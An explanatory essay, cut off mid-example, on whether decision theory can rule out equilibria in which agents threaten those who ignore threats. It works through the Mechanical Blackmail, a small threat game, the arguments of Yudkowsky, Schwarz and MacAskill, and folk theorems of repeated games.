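# Can a decision theory rule out equilibria in which everyone threatens those who ignore threats?

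## The problem and a small game that shows it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory studies cases where several agents choose and the result for each depends on what the others do. Here, a threat is a declared intention to harm another agent unless it does what you want, even though carrying out the threat would also harm you. Being known to ignore threats protects an agent, because others then have no reason to threaten it. But if an agent is known to punish anyone who ignores its threats, others have no reason to ignore them. If rational agents conclude that they should do both, they will make threats that achieve nothing and then carry them out, which leaves everyone worse off. Can a decision theory rule out this outcome?

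The question took this form in November 2012, in the comments under Stuart_Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. James Miller proposed an item for the list: an AI that means to destroy humanity might be living in a simulation whose human operators will destroy it if it tries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, objected that this was a blackmail attempt (most of this literature says "blackmail" for threats in general), because the humans would be spending resources to get a response that left the AI no better off than if they had spent nothing. He expected timeless decision theory, his own proposal, to "resolve to a no-blackmail equilibrium". He argued that if AIs leave the possibility out of all their calculations, building the simulation would change nothing, so humans have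 no motive to build it.

A commenter called Psy-Kosh asked why the blackmailer could not use the same reasoning. A blackmailer might notice that if it blackmails only those who would respond, it gives its victims a reason to become agents who never respond. So it resolves to blackmail regardless, and a victim who sees this has nothing to gain by ignoring it. Yudkowsky replied that the side that does nothing has the advantage, because the other side cannot make it responsive. Psy-Kosh answered that this blackmailer is also "doing nothing" in the relevant sense, since no victim can stop it. If both sides follow these arguments to the end, there are many blackmailers, no victims comply, and everyone loses, an outcome that Psy-Kosh thought "any sane decision theory should reject". Psy-Kosh agreed that an equilibrium without blackmail looked right, but could not see how timeless decision theory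 would reach it.

Yudkowsky answered that wise agents also ignore a blackmailer who has resolved to ignore their refusal, and so on for threats of every order. Another commenter, tim, argued that carrying out a threat nearly always has some downside for the blackmailer, so a blackmailer that inspects a victim and finds that it will never give in should not carry it out. If carrying out the threat were a net gain, the blackmailer should do it whatever the victim's attitude. Psy-Kosh replied by imagining a blackmailer that had modified itself not to make that calculation.

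Psy-Kosh and tim are arguing about what kind of agent to be, and a few terms make their argument easier to follow. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might meet. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines it as a map from observations to actions, and where agents can inspect one another, the observations may include the other agent's policy. A commitment is a policy that the agent cannot or will not later revise, like that of Psy-Kosh's self-modified blackmailer. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. This requirement is fairly weak, and many equilibria are bad for some or all of the agents. The baseline is the outcome that would have occurred without the threat, and we measure harm and benefit against it. Vladimir Nesov doubted, in the same thread, that anyone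 can fix a baseline independently of what the agents decide, but in a small invented game we can stipulate one.

### One blackmail case and three ways to decide

An agent's response to a threat depends on how it works out what would happen if it refused. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three ways of working this out, using a case called the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both itself and its target. It has written a program that will publish the information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, the blackmailer cannot stop it. The blackmailer predicts the target perfectly, and starts the program only if it predicts that the target would pay. The target has now received the blackmail letter and must decide whether to pay.

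An agent that follows causal decision theory ranks its actions by what they would cause, and holds fixed everything they cannot influence. Once the program is running, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the agent pays. The blackmailer foresaw this, so it could safely start the program. If offered the chance beforehand, the agent would spend money to bind itself to refuse, since the binding would cause the blackmailer not to start the program. But Soares and Fallenstein show that the agent turns the binding down if the blackmailer copied the agent's source code before the offer, because the agent treats whatever the copy does as beyond its influence.

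Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news of each would be. Given the letter, paying would be news of a $1,000 loss and refusing would be news of a $1,000,000 loss, so the evidential agent pays, as the causal agent does. The two agents differ when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. In a variant called the XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends the homeowner a letter only if either the house is clean and the homeowner will pay $1,000, or the house has termites and the homeowner will not pay. Paying does nothing about termites, so a causal agent refuses. An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is clean.

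The third method belongs to the family of logical decision theories, whose members are timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky summarizes the approach as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. The idea is that an accurate predictor must in some way run the target's decision procedure, just as two distant calculators can compute the same sum. So when a functional agent that has received the letter considers refusing, it imagines its procedure answering "refuse" everywhere, including in the blackmailer's prediction. In that imagined world, the blackmailer never started the program. The agent therefore compares losing $1,000 if it pays with never receiving a letter if it refuses, and it refuses. A perfect predictor knows this and doesn't blackmail the agent.

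The result does not need a perfect predictor. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*, a policy of refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better as long as *e* is below 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares work the example of 0.09 per cent, where the refuser loses $900 on average, and the functional agent refuses even while it holds a letter that it knows to be the product of a mistake. (They go on to say that it pays if the error rate is 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip for 0.11.)

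Many philosophers find this mad. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on the paper, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, with no future blackmailers watching. He says that person should of course pay: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Functional decision theory also requires an agent evaluating a refusal to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it may not in fact give, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of such suppositions.

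Everyone in this dispute assumes that the blackmailer starts the program only against targets it expects to pay. This is the most important feature of the case for Psy-Kosh's question, because it lets a target influence the blackmailer's policy by refusing. If the blackmailer instead started the program whatever it predicted, refusing would not make the letter any less likely. A functional agent that took the blackmailer's policy as fixed would then face the same choice as everyone else, between paying $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, and it would pay too. It could still refuse if the blackmailer had adopted this unconditional policy only because it expected targets to give in, but the outcome would then depend on how each side came by its policy, which the case does not specify.

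Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, taken from Slepnev, in which a logical decision theorist does worse in this way. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise neither receives anything. One player is a human and the other is an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever the human writes and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction should harm an agent. The game involves no threat, but the human gains the same advantage that Psy-Kosh's blackmailer wants, which is that the other side treats their choice as fixed and adjusts to it.

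Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version of their theory that selects a whole policy rather than a single action, and that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Threats between reasoning agents are such dilemmas, so it makes sense to model the problem as a game in which both sides choose policies.

### The threat game

The game has two players, a threatener and a target. If the threatener makes no threat, both get 0, which is the baseline. If it makes a threat and the target gives in, the target loses 3 and the threatener gains 3. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 1. Only the order of these payoffs matters. The target loses more by being punished than by giving in, so it does better to give in to a threat that is certain to be carried out.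 The threatener also loses by punishing, as tim said threateners nearly always do, so it would never punish for the sake of it.

The threatener has three policies. Under Never, it makes no threats. Under Selective, it threatens only targets it predicts would pay, as the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail does. Under Unconditional, it threatens everyone and punishes refusal, as Psy-Kosh's blackmailer does. The target has two policies. Under Pay, it gives in to any threat, and under Ignore, it gives in to none. Predictions are accurate.

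Game theory allows a policy like Selective, which depends on the other player's policy, even though both players choose at once. LaVictoire et al. (2014) describe a line of work, associated with Tennenholtz, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A stable pair of programs is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The rows and columns below are policies in the same sense, and each cell gives the threatener's payoff first.

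| | Pay | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Selective** | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |
| **Unconditional** | (3, −3) | (−1, −10) |

Three of the six cells are equilibria. In (Unconditional, Pay), the target gets −3 and would get −10 if it switched to Ignore, while the threatener gets 3, its highest payoff in the game, so neither gains by switching. In (Selective, Ignore), both get 0. The target would drop to −3 by paying, while the threatener would still get 0 under Never and would fall to −1 under Unconditional. In (Never, Ignore), both also get 0. The threatener cannot do better against a target that ignores threats, and the target would get 0 under either policy because nobody is threatening it.

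In each of the other cells, at least one player can do better by switching. In (Never, Pay), the threatener can start threatening and collect 3. In (Selective, Pay), the target can go from −3 to 0 by switching to Ignore, because the threatener would then leave it alone. Psy-Kosh feared (Unconditional, Ignore) and called it an equilibrium, but with these payoffs it is not one, because either player would gain by switching. The threatener would go from −1 to 0 by changing to Never or Selective, and the target would go from −10 to −3 by paying.

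The objection survives the correction because it was about how agents come to have their policies. Suppose the threatener chooses its policy first and the target sees it before replying. The target's best reply to Selective is Ignore, which leaves the threatener with 0, and its best reply to Unconditional is Pay, which gives the threatener 3. So the threatener chooses Unconditional. If the target chooses first instead, Pay lets the threatener take 3 from it. If it chooses Ignore, the threatener's best replies are Never and Selective, and the target keeps its 0. So the target chooses Ignore. Each player does best by choosing first, and the table doesn't specify which player does.

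Unconditional's only advantage over Selective is that it may influence the target's policy. If the threatener expects the target to pay with probability *q* and cannot change that, Selective earns 3*q* on average and Unconditional earns 3*q* − (1 − *q*), which is lower unless payment is certain. Psy-Kosh's blackmailer hopes to change the target's policy, so it risks a pointless punishment to remove the target's reason for refusing.

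The target's better policy depends on the mix of threateners it might face. If it meets a threatener of unknown type, it loses 3 under Pay whenever the threatener is Selective or Unconditional, and it loses 10 under Ignore only when the threatener is Unconditional. Ignore is therefore better when the ratio of Selective to Unconditional threateners is more than seven to three. Threateners of the type Never don't affect the comparison, since they treat both kinds of target alike. With accurate predictors that respond to policy, as in the blackmail cases of Yudkowsky and Soares, every threatener is Selective, so Ignore is better. Pay is better if the threateners are all either Unconditional or Never.

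### Two outcomes that look pathological

Two outcomes in this game strike people as failures of rationality, and the 2012 discussion tended to conflate them. In the threat equilibrium, (Unconditional, Pay), the target complies because the threatener would punish refusal. In mutual conflict, (Unconditional, Ignore), the target ignores the threat, the threatener carries it out, and both lose.

In the threat equilibrium nobody punishes anybody. The payoffs add up to zero, as they do at the baseline, and an observer would see only an agent occasionally handing over 3 units. Paying looks irrational for the target, since it is the only thing that makes the threatener's policy profitable. An agent that would never pay might have avoided the threat. In a comment on the Stuart_Armstrong thread, Strange7 claims that blackmail happens, almost by definition, only where information is incomplete. The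 threat equilibrium is a counterexample, because the threat works even though both players know the payoffs and each other's policies.

Whether the target has made a mistake depends on what one holds fixed. If the threatener's policy is fixed, paying saves the target 7 units. If the threatener can respond to the target's policy, a reputation for ignoring threats may save it 3 more. Schwarz thinks that paying is rational for someone who already faces the threat, but also that people known to refuse will face fewer threats, so it can be better for an agent to be, by his standards, irrational. He proposes changing the agent's preferences instead of its decision theory, by building a causal agent so proud that it would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. In the threat game, this amounts to lowering the target's payoff from paying below −10. Then (Unconditional, Pay) is no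 longer an equilibrium, and only the two peaceful equilibria remain. But this target has different preferences from the agents in the original question, who would rather lose 3 than 10.

Mutual conflict looks more straightforwardly irrational. Both players do worse than at the baseline, by 11 units between them, and either could have prevented it alone. Philosophers discussed this kind of conflict before LessWrong did. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island, each able to see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and aims to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. Each disposition makes sense as a way of influencing the other person, but if the first makes a threat after both have acquired these dispositions, the bomb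 goes off. Parfit was testing David Gauthier's view that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. He disagreed, because he thought someone might be better off having a disposition even if it was not rational to act on it.

Mutual conflict can still happen even though it is not an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent wants to change its policy, but a committed agent won't change its policy even if it wants to. Suppose the threatener commits to Unconditional because it expects the target to adjust, and the target commits to Ignore because it expects the threatener to adjust. If neither sees the other's commitment in time, they end up in conflict, although either plan would have succeeded against a more flexible opponent. Strange7's remark about incomplete information has more force here, because a threatener that knew for certain it was facing a committed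 ignorer would gain nothing by committing itself. Mutual conflict and the threat equilibrium therefore need separate arguments. A proof that rational agents never end up in mutual conflict would not rule out the threat equilibrium, because the target can avoid conflict by complying. An agent that escapes the threat equilibrium by refusing every threat ends up in mutual conflict whenever it meets a threatener that has committed first.

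## The view that rational agents ignore threats of every order

Yudkowsky's answer to Psy-Kosh is that agents accept the downsides of making threats only because they expect some target to give in, so the threats would stop if no target ever did. A target that considers only the immediate harm from refusing overlooks that it is being threatened because targets reason this way.

Under Stuart_Armstrong's post, Nesov asked whether ignoring blackmailers would still be a good idea in a world full of "stupid" ones, who blackmail everyone all day even though no victim ever conforms. Yudkowsky asked why such blackmailers would exist, unless they had wrongly expected victims to conform. He saw no more reason to expect them than to expect stupid anti-blackmailers, who attack anyone who would give in if a blackmailer showed up.

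In the threat game, a target that expects many Unconditional threateners should pay. Anti-blackmailers could change this by inflicting a loss of 10 on any target whose policy is Pay. If they are as common as Unconditional threateners, a target that meets one of each loses 10 under Ignore and 13 under Pay, so Ignore is better. But this reply works only if the two are about equally common. A target that has met several Unconditional threateners and no anti-blackmailers has evidence that they aren't, and learning that the threateners came about through a mistake doesn't remove that evidence.

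The payoffs give some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the side that does nothing has the advantage. A policy of ignoring threats loses nothing where nobody makes them, while a policy of threatening everyone loses 1 per encounter where nobody gives in. So a target can reasonably be a refuser without knowing anything about the threateners it will meet, but a threatener needs to believe something about its targets before threatening makes sense.

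### Threats of order 0, 1 and omega

Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he will smash her window unless she pays him. Yudkowsky would call this blackmail of order 0. A new window would cost her more than the payment, and the man would cut his hand and risk arrest by smashing it. Her rule is never to pay. If he knows this and has no other reason to smash the window, he leaves.

In a threat of order 1, the man knows about the shopkeeper's rule against paying and has decided to disregard it. He will smash the window of any shopkeeper who doesn't pay, even one with such a rule, and he points out that her rule no longer protects her. If she adopted it only to keep men like him away, she might now drop it. Yudkowsky's wise agent still refuses. In a threat of order 2, the man has foreseen that she would refuse even someone who disregards her rule, and he has decided to disregard that too. Every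 further order adds another round of foresight, but she still wouldn't pay and he would still smash the window.

Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers, and omega is the first infinite ordinal. In a threat of order omega, the man decides in advance to ignore the shopkeeper's refusals of every finite order, so she can't outdo him by going one order higher. She can refuse this threat too, but he can then ignore that refusal, which takes him to omega plus one, and so on. Yudkowsky's wise agent refuses at every ordinal, because a single exception would make the other refusals useless. If the shopkeeper refuses every threat up to order 5 but gives in at order 6, men will make threats of order 6.

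Neither of them has to think through infinitely many steps. The shopkeeper's rule "never pay" covers threats of every order and is the policy Ignore in the threat game. The man can follow an equally short rule and smash the window of anyone who doesn't pay. That rule disregards refusals of every order and is the policy Unconditional. So there is no order at which the shopkeeper finally wins, and if both follow their rules, they end up in mutual conflict. To conclude that there would be no threats, Yudkowsky needs his earlier claim that the man only started moving to higher orders because he expected her to stop at some point.

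### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky later argued for this view by comparing agents with rocks, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*. A rock doesn't respond to anything, so nobody gains by threatening it. Behaving like a rock is easy, so an agent that is doing worse than a rock could behave like one instead. A rational agent should therefore always do at least as well for itself as a rock. Yudkowsky makes one exception, for opponents that want to punish particular decision algorithms and will accept a loss to do it.

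Yudkowsky's example is a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary version, two players each choose Cooperate or Defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. Yudkowsky doesn't specify the other payoffs, so suppose each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's source code, as in Yudkowsky's work with LaVictoire and colleagues, or political actors with a record of doing what they say.

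Against a naive opponent, a player can threaten to choose Nuke unless the opponent cooperates, while planning to defect if it does. The naive opponent cooperates because it prefers 0 to −100, and the threatener gets 3. Against a rock with "Defect" painted on it, the same policy would get the threatener −100, whereas defecting would get it 1. A threatener that reads its opponent first will therefore defect without threatening the rock, and the rock will get 1, compared with the naive player's 0. Yudkowsky concludes that, as far as threats of Nuke are concerned, a rational agent "would rather be a rock".

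An agent can do better still by responding to offers while ignoring threats. Suppose its program cooperates if the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects, even if the other program threatens to play Nuke. An opponent that reads this program can get 2 by cooperating, 1 by defecting or −100 by nuking, so it cooperates and both players get 2. So Yudkowsky thinks an agent benefits from being able to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but not from being able to give in to threats.

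The rock argument is weaker than it looks, because it only sets a minimum. A target that meets an Unconditional threatener does better by paying than by behaving like a rock, so the argument gives it no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky's exception doesn't help either, because this threatener doesn't care which decision algorithm a target uses. It punishes everyone who refuses. (The post that quotes Yudkowsky imagines a threatener of this kind, which nukes the occasional rock as a lesson to its other victims.)

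Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar exception when they claim that functional decision theory outperforms its rivals. They restrict the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. A problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory is unfair. A problem with an Unconditional threatener seems fair, since the threatener responds only to whether the target pays. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, suppose someone punishes every agent that acts just as a copy of a functional agent does. The punishment depends only on actions, but the functional agent always loses. Even with a good definition, the rock argument would support refusal only where the threatener adapts to its target.

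### A dominance argument on the threat game

We can use the threat game's table to make Yudkowsky's case more exact. One policy weakly dominates another if it never does worse, whatever the other player does, and sometimes does better. Against Pay, Selective and Unconditional both earn the threatener 3. Against Ignore, Selective earns 0 and Unconditional earns −1. So Selective weakly dominates Unconditional, and a threatener that thinks the target might refuse will drop Unconditional.

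If the target can work this out, it needs to consider only Never and Selective. Against Never, it gets 0 whether it ignores or pays. Against Selective, it gets 0 by ignoring and −3 by paying. So Ignore now weakly dominates Pay, and the target drops Pay. The threatener may still choose either Never or Selective, but under both policies it makes no threats against a target that ignores them, so both players get 0.

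The target can't take the first step in this argument. Pay is the better reply to Unconditional, so neither of the target's policies dominates the other while Unconditional is still possible. The order in which weakly dominated policies are eliminated doesn't affect the outcome here, though it can in other games, which is a standard worry about the method. Selective also weakly dominates Never, and if the threatener drops Never first, or drops Never and Unconditional together, the target still ends up ignoring threats and receiving none. A bigger weakness is that the threatener must have some doubt that the target will pay, since it has no reason to prefer Selective to Unconditional if payment is certain.

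The argument also assumes that the threatener can read the target. Otherwise it can't use Selective and has to threaten either everyone or no one. Threatening everyone earns 3 from each target that pays and loses 1 on each that refuses, so it is profitable whenever more than a quarter of targets pay. A lone refuser among many payers is then threatened despite its policy. The argument further assumes that no third party is watching. The loss of 1 for carrying out a threat leaves out anything the threatener might gain by frightening onlookers. If that gain were larger than 1, Unconditional would do better than Selective against Ignore.

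Real threateners sometimes misjudge their targets. Suppose that a Selective threatener misjudges a tenth of payers and a tenth of refusers, and always punishes a target that refuses its threat. It then earns 2.7 on average against payers, because it leaves a tenth of them alone, and loses 0.1 on average against refusers. Unconditional still earns 3 and −1, so neither policy dominates the other. Unconditional is better if more than three-quarters of targets pay, and Selective is better if fewer do. So with errors of this size, the argument can't start in a population where nearly everyone pays.

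The target can tolerate a higher error rate. Against this fallible Selective threatener, it loses 1 on average by ignoring threats and 2.7 by paying, and Ignore stays better until the error rate reaches about 23 per cent. The limit was only 0.1 per cent in the Mechanical Blackmail because the punishment there was a thousand times as large as the payment, compared with little more than three times here. If all targets ignore threats, Selective loses 0.1 per encounter through its errors and Never loses nothing, so the threatener does best to give up threats altogether.

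Defenders of functional decision theory should be careful with this argument, because they reject a similar one in Newcomb's problem. An agent there can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take just that box. Causal decision theorists say that taking both boxes dominates, since the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison holds the prediction fixed while varying the choice it depends on. In their view, every method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so appeals to dominance can't settle which method is right.

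The same reply applies to the threat game if the target can see the threatener's policy. The comparison between Selective and Unconditional holds the target's policy fixed, but Unconditional does better if the target adapts to the policy it sees. A threatener that followed functional decision theory would have to take this into account.

This reasoning doesn't rely on goodwill. Soares warns against assuming that agents who follow logical decision theory are friendly to one another. Such an agent cooperates with a copy of itself because that gets it more of what it wants, and it defects if its only opponent is a rock with "Cooperate" painted on it. His main example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If humans release it in the hope that it will share the universe with them, it has no reason to share unless their decision actually depended on whether it would. In the threat game,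 a threatener of this kind takes 3 from any target it can see will pay, and refrains from threatening only when it knows the target will refuse.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

The dominance argument concerns policies that agents choose before anyone has made a threat, so a target that has already received a blackmail letter may wonder why the argument still applies. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action in advance, it should also be rational to act, predictably, as though you had. A functional agent refuses blackmail without binding itself, so it doesn't need to foresee the blackmail or use the resources a causal agent would use to bind itself. It also wouldn't want to become a causal agent temporarily when the letter arrives, because if its procedure allowed that, the blackmailer could foresee it and the agent would receive more letters.

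The same reasoning leads a functional agent to pay in a case where most people think it should. In a dilemma named after Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Causal and evidential agents would see nothing to gain by paying once they reached the city. The driver can tell that they wouldn't pay, so she leaves them in the desert. A functional agent would pay, so it usually gets the ride. In both this case and the blackmail case, the agent decides whether to hand over $1,000 after the other party has acted on a prediction of that decision. It pays the driver but refuses the blackmailer, because a disposition to pay gets it rescued in the first case and blackmailed in the second.

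Schwarz, who thinks a victim should pay one dollar to escape ruin, also questions the claim that functional agents do better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he points out that among people facing a blackmailer's demand, those who follow causal decision theory do far better. Functional agents do better only if we also count the demands they never have to face. Schwarz thinks it is reasonable to count these, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its whole lifetime. But the engineer's choice would depend on the environment, and it would be a mistake to build a functional agent in a world where someone sets out to punish such agents.

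He also argues that functional decision theory requires agents to consider more than the effects of their own dispositions. They must consider what would happen if the theory gave a different answer to everyone who uses it. He imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable but still values his own existence. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have them. He ends up much worse off than an agent in the same position who follows causal decision theory, even though his choice can't affect whether he was born.

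In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) states the case for paying as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring should choose the option with the highest payoff. A target that has received a threat and knows the threatener will carry it out if refused is in this position, so under this principle it should pay.

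MacAskill's main example is a choice between two open boxes, with no threat involved. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted the left, she would have left it empty. She makes one error in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will learn from what it does. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box, because an agent whose decision procedure selects that box will almost always find it empty and save $100. He finds this much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of the rival theories.

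Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, argued in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that we should judge a policy by how well we expect it to do before the agent learns which situation it is in. Anyone who states a decision problem should have a definite idea of how agents get into it. In the bomb case, an agent whose policy is to take the left box finds a bomb there about once in a trillion trillion times. By the same standard, a refuser who faces a threatener that errs 10 per cent of the time loses 10 on one occasion in ten, and we should count the other nine occasions too.

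MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier beliefs would lead people to ignore what they have learned. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus, would have to choose avocado. But Demski points out that a policy can include a choice for each thing the agent might learn. The best policy in advance is to choose whichever sandwich the agent turns out to prefer, so the agent chooses hummus. The best policy in advance differs from the best choice given current beliefs only when someone's treatment of the agent depends on how it would respond to what it learns. Blackmail is such a case, because the blackmailer's decision to send the letter depends on how the agent would respond to it.

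This answers the charge of ignoring evidence, but it doesn't show that an agent on the tenth occasion should care about the other nine. MacAskill would account for the benefits of being a refuser by assessing acts and dispositions separately, each by its consequences. On this view, refusing blackmail can be the wrong act and yet come from the right disposition. If so, he and Yudkowsky could agree that a target should become a refuser, and disagree only about whether to call its refusals rational.

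The disagreement has practical consequences for agents that can't bind themselves. If an agent reconsiders each choice and always takes the act that MacAskill considers rational, it will pay when the blackmail letter arrives. A blackmailer who can predict the agent will know this, even if the agent resolved beforehand to refuse. The agent can benefit from a disposition to refuse only if it will sometimes do what MacAskill considers irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think it odd to call a theory correct if it advises agents to stop following it.

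Even a functional agent benefits from refusing only if refusing affects the threatener's prediction. MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to run anything like the agent's decision procedure. If Scots tend to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take it, a predictor who knows only where the agent comes from can do better than chance. MacAskill argues that a functional agent would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of functional decision theory, reaches the opposite answer by assuming that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, an assumption that doesn't hold for this predictor.

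The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose a blackmailer writes to everyone in a town because its residents have usually paid. One resident's refusal doesn't change who gets a letter, so a functional agent whose reasoning has nothing in common with its neighbours' will pay. It will refuse if enough of them reason as it does, because it must then imagine them refusing whenever it does, and the town would never have had a record of paying.

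## The view that rationality alone cannot exclude such equilibria

The central question in Yudkowsky's case against threats is why anyone would make them if nobody gave in. One answer from game theory is that once every agent expects the others to punish disobedience, obeying and punishing can each be the best that an agent can do, even if nobody profits from the arrangement. An agent in such an equilibrium can't reason its way out alone, because it is already responding as well as possible to what the others do. The evidence for this view comes from a family of results called folk theorems.

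### What repeated play can sustain

Folk theorems concern games that the same players play repeatedly. They are called "folk" theorems because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, years before anyone published it. Rasmusen (1992) attributes the variety of folk theorems to different definitions of "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" in the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the classical version, in which an outcome can be the average result of a Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions and the players are patient enough.

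The outcome must be feasible, meaning the players can reach it on average by mixing results that the game allows. It must also give every player more than its minmax payoff, which is the most a player can secure when all the others hurt it as much as they can. No equilibrium can give a player less than this, because the player could switch to its best defence. A discount factor between 0 and 1 measures patience. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a payoff in the next round nine-tenths as much as the same payoff now.

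Suppose the threatener and the target play the threat game every day, each choosing a policy from the table and then learning which one the other chose. The threatener can hurt the target most by choosing Unconditional, and the target's best reply is to pay, so the target's minmax payoff is −3. The target can hurt the threatener most by choosing Ignore, which leaves the threatener with a minmax payoff of 0. The players could repeat any equilibrium of the single game forever, so permanent peace and permanent payment are both possible. They could also follow a five-day cycle. The threatener makes no threats for three days, on the fourth it threatens and the target pays, and on the fifth the target refuses and the threatener punishes it. The threatener averages 0.4 a day and the target −2.6, so both get more than their minmax payoffs.

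Mutual conflict happens regularly in this equilibrium of the repeated game, even though it isn't an equilibrium of the single game. It can't happen every day, because its payoffs, −1 and −10, are below the two players' minmax payoffs. With these payoffs, it can happen on at most three days in eleven.

It may seem odd that either player would go through with the fifth day. In the classical proof, if one player departs from the plan, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever, so a patient player won't depart for a brief gain. But the others may not want to keep punishing, just as tim doubted that a blackmailer would carry out a threat at a loss. Game theorists therefore often require a Nash equilibrium to be subgame perfect, meaning that each player's policy is a best reply after every possible history, including those that never occur if everyone keeps to the plan.

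Aumann and Shapley in 1976 and Rubinstein in 1979 proved that the folk theorem holds under this stricter test if players don't discount the future at all. In their construction, the others punish a deviator just long enough to wipe out its gain. Anyone who fails to punish is also punished, as is anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. Friedman had already found a simpler method that allows discounting, in which any deviation makes the players switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. This method can sustain only outcomes that everyone prefers to that equilibrium.

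Fudenberg and Maskin wanted to show that equilibria can support the full range of outcomes even when players discount the future. But punishing can hurt the punisher more than the victim. In one of their examples, the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while the victim gets 0. The punisher will accept this only if it would face a longer punishment for refusing. Whoever has to inflict that longer punishment must in turn be threatened with a still longer one, and so on. Players who discount the future hardly care about very distant rounds, so at some point extending a punishment doesn't make it much worse, and the threat of a longer one stops deterring players from refusing to punish.

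Their solution for two players is to use the same punishment for every deviation. Both players hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts over. So each player has a reason to carry out the punishment, because deviating would prolong it.

In the threat game, mutual conflict, where Unconditional meets Ignore, holds both players to their minmax payoffs. Suppose that after any deviation from the five-day cycle, the players have one extra day of conflict and then resume where they left off. If the target paid on the fifth day instead of refusing, it would lose 7 less that day. But it would then lose 10 on the extra day, compared with an average of 2.6 on a normal day, so it would end up 0.4 worse off. If the threatener spared the target, it would lose 1 less that day. But it would then lose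 1 on the extra day instead of gaining its usual average of 0.4, so it would also end up 0.4 worse off. If both players are patient enough to weigh the days almost equally, neither will deviate.

### A hundred prisoners with dials

The five-day cycle brings the threatener a small profit, but in 2023 Jessica Taylor published an example in which nobody gains anything. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* re-explains it for readers who found the original confusing. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100 degrees Celsius, and the temperature in the prison is the average of the dials. Every prisoner wants it to be as low as possible, and their bodies repair themselves, so they can't escape by dying. Whatever the others do, a prisoner who thinks only about the present round does best to choose 30, and they would all be comfortable if everyone did so.

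The players all choose 99 because they are following a rule. Each round lasts ten seconds and has a set temperature, which starts at 99. The rule is that everyone turns their dial to the set temperature. If anyone chooses a lower number, the set temperature for the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99.

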